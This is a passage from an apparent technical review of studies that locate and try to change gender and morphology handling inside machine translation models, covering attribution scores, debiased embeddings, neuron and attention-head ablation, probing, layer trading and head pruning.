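The average scores for each group of sentences give some reason to doubt that low pronoun scores indicate errors. When Flan-T5 translated into German, the average pronoun score was 0.266 for women in stereotypical jobs and 0.149 for men in stereotypical jobs, but accuracy was 64.7% for the women and 80.2% for the men. In six of eight comparisons between women and men, the pronoun score was higher for women, although the models were less accurate for women in all eight. Scores thus tended to be lower where the models did better, perhaps because a model that defaults to masculine forms can get "he" right without using the pronoun. These are differences between groups, so they don't show whether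 errors within a group have lower or higher scores.

If the caption is correct, the missing sign in the pronoun score could explain the result. "She" might count strongly against "mecánico" without preventing it, so the score would be high even though the translation was wrong. Low scores would then not identify the sentences in which the model tends to misgender women, and any benefit from using low-scoring sentences as examples would need another explanation, possibly their vocabulary. Flan-T5 translated "clerk" better with the guided examples, which Attanasio and colleagues attribute to the word appearing in one of them. Two sets of four sentences contain different professions, and WinoMT uses the same professions repeatedly.

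Some of the study's evidence favours the original explanation. In sentences with "they", Flan-T5's median pronoun score in Spanish was 0.09 when it chose a masculine form and 0.16 when it chose a feminine one. But only about 16 translations were feminine, and some professions, such as nurse and receptionist, always came out feminine.

Anyone could settle the question of the sign by recalculating it, because the study's code repository, MilaNLProc's *A Tale of Pronouns*, lists the attribution scores for both models and languages among its released data. But as of January 2025, the repository still listed the hand-translated examples as work in progress, so other researchers could not use it to rerun the exact prompts. No one seems to have published a replication of the results with guided examples. *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) nonetheless repeats the explanation,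 citing the study as showing that models overlooked the pronoun in mistranslations.

A test that doesn't need attribution better supports the broader claim that translation models neglect pronouns. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) used pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun and found that the models ignored the gender cue in most cases. In anti-stereotypical sentences, the models took masculine cues into account more consistently than feminine ones. Changing "she" to "he" and checking whether "mecánico" changes directly measures the pronoun's effect on gender and doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

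### Diagnosing gender bias with Inseq

Other studies have used attribution to diagnose gender bias without trying to correct it. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the software library that Attanasio and colleagues used to compute their scores, and demonstrated it on translation from Turkish to English. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ___" ("He/She is a ___"), and a small translation model translated the pronoun as "she" for only five of them.

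For each sentence, the researchers measured how much the Turkish word for the occupation contributed to the choice of English pronoun. They checked whether this contribution was larger for occupations further from an even gender split in US labour statistics. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Two simple gradient methods showed weak but statistically significant correlations of 0.25 and 0.22. The correlation for integrated gradients was 0.09 and not significant.

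The model's output probabilities alone revealed its gender bias more clearly than any of the attribution scores did. Sarti and colleagues compared the probabilities for "She" and "He", and the change from one to the other had the strongest correlation, −0.44, with the percentage of women in the occupation. The higher that percentage, the less the model tended to favour "He".

Attribution can still suggest where an error comes from. In another example, a multilingual model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which makes the teacher male and the job "his". "Her" had some influence on "zijn", but so did "leraar", the masculine noun the model had already written. When the researchers replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the probability of the correct pronoun, "haar" ("her"), rose by 0.20. This suggests that an early masculine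 choice can make a later one more likely. Sarti and colleagues did not turn this into a correction method, and they presented the gender study as a demonstration of the software, not a definitive analysis of bias.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues later used Inseq on 60 natural English sentences that don't reveal a person's gender. The model they tested chose masculine forms in German for 88.3% of them. They asked which source words had made it prefer, for example, "der Berater" to "die Beraterin" (a male or female adviser), and compared these with the words that 20 people had marked as affecting their own impression of the person's gender. The overlap was 83% for the words with the highest attribution, or 68% when counting only words that at least two people had marked. It was still 75% when the researchers included enough words to account for half of the attribution, so the annotators had probably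 marked a large share of the words, and the agreement may be less impressive than it looks. Hackenbuchner and colleagues hope that such findings will help reduce bias, but did not test a way to do so.

### Other ways to choose examples

Random selection is a weak baseline for Attanasio and colleagues' approach. WinoMT's scoring software already identifies the sentences that a model misgenders, so a researcher could use those as examples without calculating any gradients. Another obvious choice would be sentences whose translation stays the same when "she" becomes "he". Attanasio and colleagues tested neither, so even a reliable advantage over random examples would not have shown a practical gain.

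Attribution can also help evaluate examples already in a prompt. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) did this for a model judging whether a film review was positive or negative. It treated each example as a single input and measured its effect against a prompt with no examples. All the examples made the model less confident in the right answer. The paper did not go on to choose better examples.

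Researchers have also selected examples in other ways. Gupta and colleagues trained a model to produce compact representations of examples, then used these to find the most informative ones for each new input. Across 21 datasets, this beat standard search methods by more than 20 percentage points and the best earlier selection methods by 5. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested sets of examples on the language model itself. Their algorithm keeps a shortlist of promising sets and focuses its tests on those, which reduced the number of model calls by up to 87% compared with earlier methods. Neither study examined gender in translation, but the second approach would be easy to apply there. Researchers could test many sets of four examples on one part of WinoMT, keep the best set, and report its accuracy on sentences about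 other professions.

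## Locating gender inside the model and trying to change it

Attanasio and colleagues changed only the prompt. Other researchers have looked for gender information inside the model and tried to change it, first in word vectors and later in individual neurons and attention heads.

### Debiased word embeddings

A translation model starts by looking up a vector for each word, known as an embedding. Embeddings learned from ordinary text absorb stereotypes, so "nurse" may lie closer to "she" than "engineer" does. Hard debiasing, a method from 2016, tries to remove this difference. It takes ten pairs of words such as "woman" and "man", finds the direction $g$ along which the two words in each pair mainly differ, and subtracts that direction from every word that ought to be neutral:

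$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\, g$$

With $g = (1, 0)$, the vector for "nurse" changes from (0.5, 2) to (0, 2), and the vector for "engineer" changes from (−0.4, 0.3) to (0, 0.3). A further step makes the two words in pairs such as "dad" and "mom" equally distant from each neutral word.

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) notes that hard debiasing leaves stereotypical information behind. In the example, the second number for "nurse" could still be close to the one for "receptionist", and a classifier could use that to guess the stereotype. A later method, LEACE, changes the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover gender from them.

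In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) applied debiased embeddings to translation. They trained English-Spanish models on 16.6 million sentence pairs. The encoder, the decoder or both started from ordinary embeddings (GloVe), hard-debiased ones, or GN-GloVe, which confines gender to a few of each vector's entries.

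The gender test had about 1,000 sentences such as "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." The Spanish for "friend" should be "amiga" here, and "amigo" if the sentence has "him". Other versions used the names Mary and John. All the models wrote "amigo" for "him" and "John" almost every time. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of sentences with "her" or "Mary" in which each model wrote "amiga".

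| Embeddings | Used in | BLEU | "her" | "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | – | 29.78 | 99.8 | 69.5 |
| GloVe | encoder | 30.21 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| GloVe | decoder | 30.24 | 95.0 | 4.0 |
| GloVe | both | 30.62 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard-debiased | encoder | 30.16 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Hard-debiased | decoder | 30.09 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard-debiased | both | 29.95 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe | encoder | 29.12 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
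| GN-GloVe | decoder | 30.13 | 97.2 | 51.8 |
| GN-GloVe | both | 30.74 | 99.6 | 56.4 |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report gains of up to one BLEU point, but ordinary GloVe embeddings account for 0.84 of the 0.96 points. They also report a 30-point improvement in gender accuracy, but it applies only to "Mary", since the model without pre-trained embeddings was already almost perfect for "her". Ordinary GloVe in both the encoder and decoder achieved 20 of those 30 points.

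The scores for hard-debiased embeddings range from 0 to 100 depending on where the researchers put them, and removing a gender direction can't easily explain that range. For each pronoun or name, the test sentences differ only in the occupation. A model that gets "friend" wrong in one will probably get it wrong in nearly all of them, so the 1,000 sentences may amount to little more than one test item per pronoun or name. The models could also relearn what the debiasing had removed, because training continued to update the embeddings.

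The test did not score the translation of the occupation itself. In one example, using GN-GloVe in both places was the only setting that translated a female refrigeration mechanic as "mecánica". Several others produced the feminine "amiga" but the masculine "mecánico".

### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

A year later, Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, tried a method that doesn't require knowing where the model represents gender. They wrote two sentences for each of 194 professions, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They then trained existing models further on these 388 sentences and their translations, which took minutes on a single graphics processor.

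Training on such a narrow set makes a model forget how to translate other text. Saunders and Byrne tried two remedies. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training loss $L$ for moving parameters $\theta_j$ away from their old values:

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}})^2$$

The weight $F_j$ is large for parameters that matter to the original task, so training mostly changes the others.

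The second remedy, rescoring, keeps the original model's translation and can change only its genders. If the original model wrote "der Arzt" for a female doctor, a program lists the versions that differ in gender, including "die Ärztin", and the fine-tuned model picks the most probable one. The table gives BLEU on ordinary text and accuracy on WinoMT.

| Model | German: BLEU | Accuracy | Spanish: BLEU | Accuracy | Hebrew: BLEU | Accuracy |
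|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned until it converged | 36.5 | 85.3 | 25.3 | 72.4 | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 42.2 | 74.2 | 27.2 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 65.2 |
| Original, rescored by converged model | 42.5 | 81.7 | 27.7 | 68.4 | 23.6 | 63.8 |

Rescoring raised accuracy by 12 to 22 points and lowered BLEU by at most 0.2. It also works without access to a system's parameters. Rescoring the output of SYSTRAN, a commercial translator, raised its German accuracy from 48.6% to 78.4%.

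The models might have learned only the feminine forms of the professions in the test. To check this, Saunders and Byrne removed every WinoMT profession from the training set and added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" in their place. Accuracy still rose in all three languages, to 71.2%, 64.1% and 56.5% without rescoring.

They did not measure minimal pair accuracy, but high accuracy sets a lower limit on it. If every sentence has a partner with the opposite pronoun, and a share $a$ of the sentences is correct, at least $2a - 1$ of the pairs are correct in both versions. For the rescored German translations, this gives 2 × 0.817 − 1, or about 63%. The figure is approximate because some WinoMT sentences have no partner, but it still rules out the explanation that the model had merely swapped one default for another. For Hebrew, the same calculation gives only 28%.

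### Changing individual neurons

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) had already tried to change gender deeper in the model than the embeddings, which are only its input. They used an LSTM encoder-decoder, a design that Transformers have since replaced. The top layer of its encoder had 500 neurons. For each neuron, they trained a small classifier to predict the gender of the translated word from that neuron's activity alone. Then, at the source word whose translation they wanted to change, they set the most predictive neurons to values typical of the other gender and had the model translate the sentence again.

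In English-to-Spanish translation, changing the five best gender neurons gave the translated word the desired gender in 21% of cases, and changing more neurons didn't help. Verb tense was much easier to change. Changing a single neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and lowered the BLEU score by about two points. Bau and colleagues suspected that the model spreads gender over more neurons than it does tense.

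Their experiment was also an imperfect test of gender bias, because many of the words were ordinary nouns with a fixed grammatical gender in Spanish. The model could change the gender only by choosing another noun. For "the interested parties", it switched between "las partes interesadas" and "los partidos interados". The second version uses the wrong noun (it means political parties) and misspells the adjective. In such cases, a low success rate may be the better outcome. Still, as of May 2025, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* identified no other attempt to control gender in translation through a model's internals.

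*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) returned to neurons, using two current families of language model, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers looked for neurons in the feed-forward blocks that were much more active on one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) than on the other two. Most of the neurons they found were in the first few layers. When they then asked a model to rewrite a sentence in the feminine, for example, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons.

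In a sample of 200 rewritten sentences, two annotators found the requested gender in about 97% on average, compared with 86% when the model had only the instruction. The share that kept the original meaning fell from about 96% to 93%, mainly because of one annotator's ratings. The effect was much smaller when measured by word counts. For Qwen 2.5 on the larger dataset, the share of words that were feminine rose by 0.17 percentage points, or roughly one more feminine word per 600 words.

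You et al. tested only English-to-English rewriting. An English sentence often needs just a new pronoun, while an Italian or Spanish one may also need a different article, noun ending and adjective. The same neurons might help a model translate "they" without choosing a gender, but the study doesn't provide evidence for that.

### Attention to the pronoun

*Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, by researchers at Tilburg University, studied how information gets from "she" to the profession in three encoder-decoders translating into Italian. Minimal pair accuracy was 6.1% for OPUS-MT, 30.2% for NLLB-200 and 38.5% for mBART. Most of the pairs a model got right involved professions associated with women, such as librarian. For professions like mechanic, the models usually wrote the masculine form for both pronouns.

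The researchers then looked at the encoder's attention from the profession word to the pronoun. Attention to "she" was concentrated in a few specialised heads, while attention to "he" was weaker and more spread out.

In their next study, Manna and colleagues followed one language model through two stages of training for translation. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on monolingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after training on instructions for translation tasks. The table shows attention to "she" in one of the most responsive heads, together with results for Italian. The last column shows the prior bias, the masculine share when "they" replaces the pronoun.

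| Model | Attention to "she" | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.11 | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 0.17 | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 0.19 | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Attention rose most in the first stage, when minimal pair accuracy didn't improve. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to find the pronoun before it learned to use it. The figures are equally compatible with attention being a poor guide to what the model uses. The same head paid little attention to "she" when the model was translating the other person in the sentence, so it doesn't respond to pronouns indiscriminately. But Manna and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend a causal test.

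### Switching the heads off

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) carried out that test in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*. They used TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, three language models with 7 or 9 billion parameters that were trained further for translation. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are built on Google's Gemma 2.

They ranked every attention head by how strongly it attended to the pronoun while the model was writing the profession and its article. They made separate rankings for "she" and "he", using sentence pairs that the model got right. They then set the output of the top head to zero, then the top two, and so on up to 20. After each step they measured the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as "il" and "la" in Italian, at the point where the model had to choose one. The article is a good proxy for the noun's gender because the two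 agreed at least 97% of the time. They left out German because its articles can be ambiguous ("der" is masculine in some grammatical cases and feminine in others).

Switching off the top-ranked heads often reversed the choice. As a control, switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads hardly changed the probabilities. The flip rate is the share of correct choices that became wrong.

| Language | Model | Heads off | Feminine flips | Masculine flips |
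|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | TowerInstruct | 4 (0.4%) | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| Italian | GemmaX2 | 12 (1.8%) | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| Italian | TowerPlus | 7 (1.0%) | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| French | TowerInstruct | 5 (0.5%) | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| French | GemmaX2 | 17 (2.5%) | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| French | TowerPlus | 16 (2.4%) | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Spanish | TowerInstruct | 6 (0.6%) | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | GemmaX2 | 17 (2.5%) | 51.1% | 5.0% |
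| Spanish | TowerPlus | 15 (2.2%) | 19.2% | 0.6% |

The number of heads differs because the researchers stopped where each curve began to level off. Random heads are a fairly easy control, since many heads do little in any given sentence. Heads that attend just as strongly to some other word would have been a harder control.

Manna and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a correction mechanism. In their account, the model uses masculine forms by default, and these heads carry the signal from "she" that overrides the default. Without the heads, the model falls back on the masculine, while forms that were already masculine remain because they need no correction.

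The masculine default could produce this asymmetry even if the heads carried both pronouns equally well. Suppose the model adds up a score and writes the masculine form if the total is positive. The default contributes +2, "he" adds 3 and "she" subtracts 3, so the totals are 5 and −1 and both forms are correct. Switching off the heads that carry the pronoun makes both totals 2. The model then writes the masculine form for both pronouns, so only the translation of "she" becomes wrong.

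If that is what happens, "he" should flip more often when the profession suggests a woman. In GemmaX2's Italian translations, masculine forms flipped in 15.6% of such cases, but never for professions associated with men. The difference was in the same direction for every model and language, though masculine flips were always much rarer than feminine ones. This suggests that the heads also carry some information about "he". Manna and colleagues found stronger attention to "she" in every model. This is separate evidence for a special feminine signal, but it is again only correlational.

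TowerPlus kept the feminine form in more than 70% of cases after losing its top-ranked heads, so the gender information must also travel by other routes. A head that receives the pronoun's gender indirectly, through another word, would get a low rank because it doesn't attend to the pronoun. Manna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the three languages in the ablation are closely related and that their tests detect only masculine and feminine forms.

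The experiment shows causally that a few heads help the model get feminine forms right, but it only made translations worse. Manna and colleagues didn't try to reduce the bias and describe their work as primarily diagnostic. An obvious next experiment would be to amplify the heads' output, or train only those heads, and measure both minimal pair accuracy on whole translations and general translation quality. The four heads in TowerInstruct seem a promising target because their effect is so large. But amplifying heads that are necessary for correct feminine forms may not produce more of those forms. In the sentences that the model gets wrong, the signal may be missing before it reaches these heads, so amplifying them wouldn't help.

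### What ordinary translation training achieved

Any such intervention would have to compete with ordinary translation training, which improved pronoun use without anyone knowing which heads were involved. The table shows the head-ablation study's results for Gemma 2 and the two models built on it, with all heads switched on.

| Language | Measure | Gemma 2 | GemmaX2 | TowerPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
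| Italian | Minimal pair accuracy | 10.2% | 43.2% | 64.3% |
| Italian | Masculine without a cue | 85.7% | 78.1% | 89.1% |
| Spanish | Minimal pair accuracy | 20.4% | 72.2% | 87.0% |
| Spanish | Masculine without a cue | 87.4% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| French | Minimal pair accuracy | 10.4% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| French | Masculine without a cue | 83.7% | 73.0% | 90.6% |
| German | Minimal pair accuracy | 23.9% | 68.1% | 79.9% |
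| German | Masculine without a cue | 86.1% | 69.1% | 89.4% |

In Italian, TowerPlus gets more than six times as many pairs right as Gemma 2. Some of this gain may reflect better translation in general, since Gemma 2 had no special training for the task and got no examples in the prompt. Still, the gain is far larger than any that researchers got in the studies above by changing the gender components they had located.

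In the earlier Llama 2 experiment, minimal pair accuracy rose as the masculine default weakened, but TowerPlus uses the pronoun best and still has the strongest masculine default, slightly stronger than Gemma 2's. A model can therefore learn to follow "she" without becoming any less likely to default to the masculine when the text gives no clue about gender.

Ordinary training still has not solved the case where the English leaves gender open, and changing the located components might help. Savoldi and colleagues found that the extra time needed to edit feminine versions was largest in this case, and TowerPlus chooses the masculine here about nine times in ten. Weakening that default inside the model would change how often it chooses the masculine, but neither guess is correct when the source doesn't specify a gender. Offering both forms may serve users better, and the rescoring program of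 Saunders and Byrne already generates the alternatives from a finished translation.

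## Redesigning and training models from what probes and attention showed

Some researchers used findings about models' internals to decide how to build a translation model or what to train it on, rather than to change a finished model. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2021 and concerns encoder-decoders.

### Teaching the decoder morphology

Morphology is the way words change form to mark such things as case, number and tense. Where English has only "small", German has "klein", "kleine", "kleiner" and several other forms, and a model that translates into German has to pick the right one. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained LSTM encoder-decoders on TED talks and probed them for each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, to find out where the models hold morphological information.

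For Arabic words, the probe was right 89.6% of the time with vectors from an encoder, but only 43.9% with vectors from a decoder. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the decoder learned very little about word structure (morphology), partly because attention let it rely on the encoder. They suggested training models on translation and morphology together.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017), including four of the five researchers from the first study, tried this in *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*. They found a similar gap for full morphological tags, which record details such as case and gender as well as part of speech. In German, the probe scored 89.5% on the encoder and 44.6% on the decoder.

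They tried three ways of teaching the decoder more. In the first, the model wrote the translation and then a tag for each of its words. In the second, every source sentence appeared twice in the training data, once with a marker asking for the translation and once with a marker asking for the tags. The third method gave the decoder a second output layer, so that it predicted both the words $y$ and the tags $m$. Training then maximised a weighted sum:

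$$(1-\lambda)\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log P(m \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the model learns only to translate, and with $\lambda = 1$ it learns only to tag. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 gave the best BLEU for every language pair.

The third method worked best, raising BLEU by up to 0.6 points and the decoder's tagging accuracy by 3 points. The second did about as well when translating from English into German, and the first lowered BLEU. By Kocmi and colleagues' thresholds, a gain of 0.6 points may be too small for readers to notice. Dalvi and colleagues compared their methods only with the same model without tags. They cite a 2016 model by García-Martínez, Barrault and Bougares that already predicted each word's dictionary form and morphology, so the idea of training on morphology did not depend on the probe.

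### The decoder's weakness disappears

Belinkov and colleagues later released a modified version of their paper with very different decoder figures. The table shows the probe's accuracy on Arabic parts of speech, in percent.

| Version | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder of a model without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.6 | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| Modified | 89.6 | 86.7 | 85.5 |

The gap between encoder and decoder almost vanished in the modified version. The explanation for the gap no longer held either, because the original decoder had seemed to learn more about words without attention, while the modified one learned slightly less. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), by the same five researchers, then examined German, Czech and Russian and found no consistent difference between encoder and decoder. In several cases the decoder did better.

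Dalvi and colleagues' figures are therefore doubtful too. The 2019 study also reports the accuracy of ignoring the neural network and giving each word its most frequent tag. This was 68.3% in German and 70.4% in Czech, far above the 44.6% and 36.4% that Dalvi and colleagues got from their decoders, even though the 2019 study used more than twice as many tags. The decoder had just received the word as input, so a probe should be able to do at least as well as a lookup table. The test data differed, so this comparison does not prove that the probe was faulty, but it is a much more demanding check than the 20% baseline Belinkov and colleagues used for their original result.

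The decoder may never have had the weakness that the extra training was meant to fix. The BLEU improvement can still be real, because a model trained on only 210,000 sentence pairs might benefit from grammatical tags for other reasons. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence for the finding that inspired it.

### Better morphology without better translations

The probes more strongly supported another design choice, which was to have models read single characters instead of whole words. Models can also read subwords, which are frequent pieces of words. When Belinkov and colleagues replaced words with characters in their Arabic-English model, the probe's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 95.4% and BLEU rose from 24.7 to 28.4. This BLEU gain is about six times the best gain from training on tags.

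The 2019 study shows why choosing character models for their higher probe accuracy would often be a mistake. This table compares subword and character models that translate into English.

| Source language | Morphology probe: subwords | Morphology probe: characters | BLEU: subwords | BLEU: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 78.5 | 80.5 | 35.6 | 34.9 |
| Czech | 78.6 | 88.3 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
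| Russian | 80.0 | 88.8 | 22.4 | 21.3 |

Character models produced much better morphology in Russian, but their BLEU score was more than a point lower. The researchers suggest that these models handle grammatical links between distant words poorly, and that such links matter a great deal in German.

Belinkov and colleagues had already found that translation quality and the morphological information in a model's vectors do not always rise together. Adding a second layer to their Arabic-Hebrew model raised BLEU by 1.1 points, but the second layer's vectors held less morphological information than the first layer's. They also trained a model to copy Arabic sentences, which it did almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for predicting morphology than those of the translation models.

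Current models, including large language models, mostly use subwords. Translation researchers had adopted them by 2016, before any of these probes, because subwords let a model handle rare words with a limited vocabulary.

### Trading decoder layers for encoder layers

Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, asked at which layer a model turns source words into target words. They took the vectors from one layer of an English-German Transformer, applied a learned linear transformation, and fed the result into the model's final layer. If the encoder's vector for "room" comes out as "Zimmer", that layer already contains a translation of the word. Encoder vectors follow English word order, so the researchers used the decoder's attention weights to match them to the German words.

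By this measure, the encoder's word embeddings already gave the right German word 40.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 49.2% after the sixth and last encoder layer. An untrained encoder scored 23.7%, so what the probe itself learned did not account for all of the trained encoder's accuracy. Accuracy in the decoder rose from 13.7% to 70.8%, with more than a third of the increase in its fourth layer.

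Xu and colleagues inferred that the encoder does part of the translating and that some decoder layers are "lazy", so a model might manage with fewer decoder layers if it had more encoder layers. Their figures do not clearly support this. The least productive decoder layer added 4.7 points of accuracy, while the most productive encoder layer added only 1.9, which could equally be a reason to remove encoder layers instead.

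A simpler reason to shorten the decoder is speed. An encoder processes all the words of the source sentence in parallel, once, while every decoder layer has to run again for each word of the translation. The table shows the results of Xu and colleagues moving layers between the encoder and decoder, with times for translating 3,003 sentences.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | BLEU | Seconds | Speed-up |
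|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 27.96 | 44 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 28.61 | 31 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 3 | 28.53 | 25 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 2 | 28.47 | 19 | 2.32 |
| 11 | 1 | 27.02 | 13 | 3.38 |
| 18 | 4 | 29.38 | 32 | 1.38 |

Each decoder layer they removed saved about six seconds. By contrast, going from 8 to 18 encoder layers added only one second.

The model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers translated more than twice as fast as the standard one and scored slightly higher, by 0.2 to 0.5 BLEU points in three language pairs. The model with an 18-layer encoder made statistically significant gains of 0.8 to 1.4 points, but it has almost 50% more parameters than the standard one and took almost 60% longer to train. Xu and colleagues did not test an equally large model with the layers split evenly, so the gain may come mostly from size.

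They also compared their models with a rival way of speeding up the decoder, which replaces its attention to earlier words with a simple average. It scored 28.13 BLEU with a speed-up of 1.52. The model with nine encoder layers and three decoder layers was both better and faster. This counts as a practical gain, since the translations cost less time and were no worse.

It is much less clear that the probe deserves the credit. Xu and colleagues note that Kasai and colleagues independently arrived at a similar design, with twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer. Kasai and colleagues argued for it on grounds of speed, comparing it with systems that produce all the words of a translation at once. Xu and colleagues also could not determine from the probe how many encoder and decoder layers to use. They learned that one decoder layer was too few by training such a model. For their largest model,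 they chose four decoder layers based on BLEU scores from earlier trials, then tried a few encoder depths.

Some specialised translation models still use this design. SMaLL-100, one of the two models on which Sennrich and colleagues tested contrastive decoding, has twelve encoder layers and three decoder layers. Prompted language models usually have no separate encoder and run all their layers for every word they generate, so their developers cannot shift layers from the decoder to an encoder in the same way.

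### Specialised heads and pruning

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used relevance propagation to rank the 48 attention heads of a Transformer encoder, eight in each of six layers, by how much they contributed to the model's predictions. In each layer, a few heads mattered far more than the rest, and most of the important ones had a recognisable role.

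Positional heads nearly always attended to the word just before or just after. Syntactic heads connected words in a grammatical relation. For example, in an English-Russian model trained on news and similar text, one head picked out a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance between the two. One head in the first layer attended mostly to the rarest words in the sentence.

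To find out whether the model needed the remaining heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1. They then continued training with a penalty for every gate that was likely to be open:

$$L' = L + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary translation loss, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could remove the heads whose gates were closed.

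Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads cost only 0.15 BLEU points. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, removing 44 cost 0.25. Voita and colleagues then added gates to the decoder's heads as well, 144 heads in all. They also trained new models that had the pruned layout from the start. These are the BLEU scores for English to Russian:

| Heads left | Pruned after training | Same layout from the start |
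|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.60 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

Almost half of the attention heads could be removed without reducing translation quality. But models trained without the extra heads from the start did worse, so a developer would still have to train the full model first and could save computation only when using the pruned one.

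Pruning removed the specialised heads last. In the subtitles model, all the roles were still present when only 17 encoder heads remained, and with further pruning some positional heads began to track syntax as well. This supports the claim that the roles matter for translation. But the pruning did not rely on that claim, because the gates responded only to the translation loss and the penalty, so Voita and colleagues could have pruned the same heads without knowing what any of them did.

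*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests a theoretical reason why so many heads are dispensable, based on a mathematical model far simpler than a translation system. If the data have $F$ hidden features and the model has $H$ heads, about $H - F$ heads can be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one head per feature.

### Pruning without knowing what heads do

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned heads without studying their roles at all. They gave each head a multiplier $\xi_h$, set to 1, and measured how sensitive the model's loss was to it:

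$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

They then removed the heads with the lowest scores. Calculating the scores takes no longer than ordinary training on the same sentences, and ranking heads by these scores worked better than ranking them by how much BLEU changed when each was removed.

Without retraining, Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads from a large English-French Transformer before quality dropped noticeably. Voita and colleagues removed almost half, but they let the model adapt while the gates on its heads closed. The models also differed in size and language. The results therefore give no reason to think that knowing the heads' roles makes pruning more effective.

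Both teams found that the heads through which the decoder attends to the source sentence were the hardest to remove without hurting translation. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best of the sixteen such heads in the last decoder layer, BLEU fell by more than 13 points. Most encoder heads were expendable. When the team removed each of the model's 96 encoder heads in turn, only eight removals changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it.

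Neither study measured a speed-up in translation. Michel and colleagues timed BERT, a language model they used to classify pairs of sentences. With half of its heads removed, it ran up to 17.5% faster on large batches of text, but only about 2% faster on one example at a time. The gain is limited partly because heads hold only about a third of the parameters in these models, and removing them does not speed up the feed-forward blocks.

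Pruning encoder heads would probably speed up translation even less, although they are the easiest to remove. Voita and colleagues' model was the same basic size as the standard model that Xu and colleagues timed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ten more encoder layers added about a second to a half-minute run. At that rate, the standard model's six encoder layers together take less than a second of its 44-second run, so removing most of their heads would save a few percent of the time at best.

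To reduce memory use, many current language models, including Gemma 2, have groups of attention heads share some of the vectors stored for earlier words. This design does not require knowing what any head does. Researchers have since also used the heads they locate to decide which parts of a language model to fine-tune.

### Training attention on the words translators use

Some translation errors occur because the model doesn't use the previous sentence. In a French translation of "The chair is old. It creaks.", "it" has to be "elle" because "chaise" (chair) is feminine. A model that translates the second sentence alone has to guess the pronoun's gender, and will often write "il".

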